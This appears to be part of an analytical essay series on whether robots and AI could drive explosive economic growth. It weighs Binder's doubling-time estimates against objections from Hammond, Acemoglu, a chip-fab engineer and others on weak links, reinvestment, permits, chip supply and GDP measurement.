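Jones and Tonetti base their argument on past automation. They point out that a company replaces a worker with a machine when the two cost the same, so the switch adds nothing to productivity. Productivity rises later because machines have improved at a given task at least three percentage points a year faster than people. Jones and Tonetti used ChatGPT to estimate the share of tasks each industry had automated at different dates, which is a rough method.

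The formula for substitution shows how much depends on the share of tasks left. Suppose that machines do every other task in unlimited amounts and all workers move to the tasks that remain:

| Tasks left to people | Highest possible output, no substitution | Highest possible output, elasticity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20 times today's | 400 times |
| 20% | 5 times | 25 times |
| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |

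Binder's 20-fold figure is the strictest case when 5% of the work is not automated. Weak links therefore allow very large growth if AI does nearly everything, but little if it does half. Jones and Tonetti's slow path assumes that the share of work not automated shrinks gradually, as it has in the past.

Binder also replies that an economy that builds machines needs construction, machining and assembly, and could expand without automating doctors or babysitters. That answer is convincing for physical output, but it makes his forecast depend on robots that can maintain a furnace or wire a factory as well as people can.

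### Reinvestment and customers

By Binder's account, people in rich countries consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. Building extra factories makes little sense without workers to staff them. With robots, an economy that reinvested half its output would double every 20 months.

Economists usually estimate the share by assuming that people weigh consumption now against more later, which gives a growth rate of

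(g − ρ) ÷ η,

where g is the Von Neumann rate, ρ is how much people discount the future, and η is how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Values of 0.1 a year for ρ and 1.5 for η reproduce the last row of the table for Part 1, cutting 0.59 to about 0.32. A person who feared that a disaster might end it all would discount the future more and invest less. Binder doesn't trust this method to predict behavior in such an unusual economy. He relies more on competition, noting that if two equal countries could grow at 0.8 a year and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested half, the first would have about twice the output after two years.

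The economist Samuel Hammond raises a different objection, that nobody would buy so much. In *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023), he argues that production and consumption have to match in the long run, so if owners spent all their income on more factories, profits would collapse and the result would resemble China's empty cities. Like Mayne, he also thinks limited time caps what people can consume.

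Binder's answer works well for the first few doublings. Giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or at least five and a half years of growth at 20 months per doubling. But ten times today's energy use would be only 25 kW per person, one-fortieth of Shulman's million watts. Growth beyond tenfold would need new things for people to want, or the rivalry between states described in "Scenarios for compute and energy use per person".

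### Construction time and permits

Equipment earns nothing while it waits for a factory to open. If an economy could grow at rate k without delays, and each machine takes τ years to come into use, its growth rate satisfies

g = k × e^(−gτ).

Without a delay, the economy in Binder's model grows at a rate of 0.79 a year. A five-year delay for all equipment would cut that to 0.24, or a doubling every 2.9 years. With the same delay, machines good enough to make k ten times larger would raise growth only to 0.54.

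The delays in Binder's own estimates are much shorter. A factory's materials arrive throughout construction, so the average delay between delivery and use is about half the construction period. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, and Binder thinks robots could build most factories in three to six months. Even if buildings took an average of two years to come into use, and equipment about a month, his growth rate would still be 0.48.

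Permits could take far longer, but Binder leaves out all regulatory time in his fastest estimates, in Part 3. He also assumes that each job takes as little time as the fastest known example. The estimates therefore exclude delays that builders already face, such as the wait for a grid connection.

Binder expects regulation to slow growth but not stop it. In a podcast interview reposted by Grilo, he argued that competition makes restraint unstable, because robots could move to the next state or country and bring it great wealth. This argument is weaker if few places can build an automated economy. If building one requires the most advanced chips, a few governments could control it, because few companies make those chips and the machines that print them. Those governments would have much less control if older chips are good enough for robots.

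### Whether chips would be the slowest industry

The sharpest dispute among readers of Part 1 was about chips. One commenter thought that doubling the output of advanced chips could be the main limit on doubling everything else, perhaps only after several doublings. Binder replied that chips are too small a part of the economy's equipment to matter much, and that a larger chip industry could make up for long production times. He was describing an economy that had already adapted to rapid growth, and said he had not studied chips in detail. The commenter doubted that more spending could expand such a complex industry so quickly. Another reader suggested that production of older kinds of chips would be easier to scale up.

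Binder's argument about size is incomplete. Data centers make up only 0.5% of output in his fastest-growing economy, but even a small input can limit the rest of the economy if nothing can replace it. In Part 4, he accepts that chips and robots might limit growth more than energy does.

*Why AGI May Not Significantly Accelerate Chip Manufacturing*, by an engineer at a Samsung chip factory in the US, makes the strongest case that AI would do little to speed up chip production. He imagines AI that does all office work at ten times human speed, then adds capable humanoid robots. He guesses that output of advanced chips would grow 17 to 18% a year over the next two to three years, instead of 14%.

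His reasons are mostly physical. A wafer can take months to finish, and engineers have to make real wafers to find faults that no simulation predicts. Concrete needs about a month to reach full strength, and new equipment has to run for weeks or months before some faults appear. Advanced factories already need almost no people except for repairs, so robots would add little.

Part of this estimate is already out of date, since output of the most advanced wafers was recently growing about 30% a year. The engineer said he would change his mind if ASML went from 65 machines a year to more than 200 within two years, but its plans for 2027 fall far short of that. His estimate covers only the next two to three years, so it doesn't contradict Binder's figures for a later economy.

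How much chips would limit growth depends largely on how much computing a robot needs. Binder's economy has about 20 million robots after four years. If each needs 10^15 FLOP/s, together they would need 20 million H100-equivalents, less than half a year of present output. If each needs 10^17 FLOP/s, they would need 2 billion, or 44 years of present output. Because of this hundredfold range, uncertainty about the brain matters more here than uncertainty about factories.

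### Physical output and GDP

Binder forecasts tonnes and kilowatt-hours and does not convert them into GDP, the money value of everything an economy produces. If machines made everything, including more machines, the prices of manufactured goods would fall very quickly. People would then spend a growing share of their income on things that were still scarce, such as land or other people's time. Economists call the rising relative cost of human services "cost disease".

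GDP growth is roughly the average growth of each product's output, weighted by the product's share of spending. If machine-made goods account for 20% of spending and their output doubles in a year (69% growth in log terms), they add about 14% to GDP. If their share has shrunk to 2%, the same doubling adds only 1.4%. Physical output could therefore grow far faster than GDP for years, and an economist who expected GDP to grow a few percent a year could agree with Binder about the number of factories.

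Physical output is a better guide to energy use than GDP, since a cheap machine needs as much electricity as an expensive one of the same kind. But if machines became so cheap that they added little to GDP, that would be a reasonable sign that demand for more of them was limited. If people mostly valued scarce land and human company, few would pay for another doubling of machinery.

### The case for much slower growth

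Daron Acemoglu, who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2024, made the best-known low estimate in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's work that AI will affect by the average saving on that work:

4.6% of tasks × 14% lower costs ≈ 0.66%.

That is the total rise in productivity over ten years, and extra investment brings the rise in GDP to about 1%. He thought even this might be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy for AI to learn.

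The multiplication is reasonable for small changes, and the result depends on the 4.6% share of tasks. Binder objects that Acemoglu in effect froze AI at its 2023 abilities for a decade. This is fair, since researchers at the leading AI companies have largely stopped writing their own code. But a larger share of tasks alone doesn't produce Binder's growth rates. If AI affected half of all tasks and saved 30% on each, the same formula would give a one-time gain of 15%. To grow by more than 100% a year, an economy has to make its own workers, and Acemoglu's method leaves that out.

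Hammond addresses that possibility directly. He is responding to Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who reviewed the arguments about "explosive" growth, meaning GDP growth of 30% a year or more. In the simplest version of the models they use, output is

Y = A × K^α,

where K includes AI workers and A is technology. If α is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate. If α is slightly below 1, each extra machine adds less than the last and growth fades. If α is above 1, growth keeps speeding up. Hammond argues that a forecast shouldn't depend on such a fine distinction.

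Erdil and Besiroglu reply that research makes up for falling returns, because more AI workers also mean more AI researchers, who improve A. Taking 0.32 as the return to research, they find that growth speeds up for any α above 0.68, because the two then add up to more than 1. Hammond doubts that the return would stay at 0.32. US research productivity has halved about every 13 years, and he expects the return to fall towards zero as AI researchers multiply, unless there is a major breakthrough. He also argues that gains in one industry may not spread to the whole economy. For example, a better way of making pizza doesn't help to make hamburgers.

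The argument about research does not affect Binder's calculation, which assumes no new ideas. The calculation does assume that α is 1, since doubling every industry doubles output. That assumption is reasonable while an economy can copy its mines, factories and power plants, but it fails when the economy runs out of sunlight, land or capacity to shed heat. From today's level, energy use would double about eight times before solar panels covered all the land, so falling returns would still allow a huge expansion. Hammond's argument about customers is therefore harder for Binder to answer.

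Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, before the economy settles at a higher but steady rate, and he finds it hard to imagine growth of 30% a year lasting long. Erdil and Besiroglu considered nine objections to explosive growth, including regulation, production bottlenecks and slow automation, and found most unlikely to be decisive. But they thought high confidence in explosive growth was unwarranted, partly because nobody knows how strictly governments would regulate AI or how much physical bottlenecks would matter.

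In an interview published as Epoch AI's *Economics of AI*, one speaker points out that if an overlooked bottleneck has been holding the economy back all along, removing it could bring faster growth than the models predict. Electricity may be an example, because the US grid has expanded slowly for reasons that have little to do with the cost of panels or turbines. If AI shortened the studies and queues, the first doubling could come sooner than today's construction times suggest.
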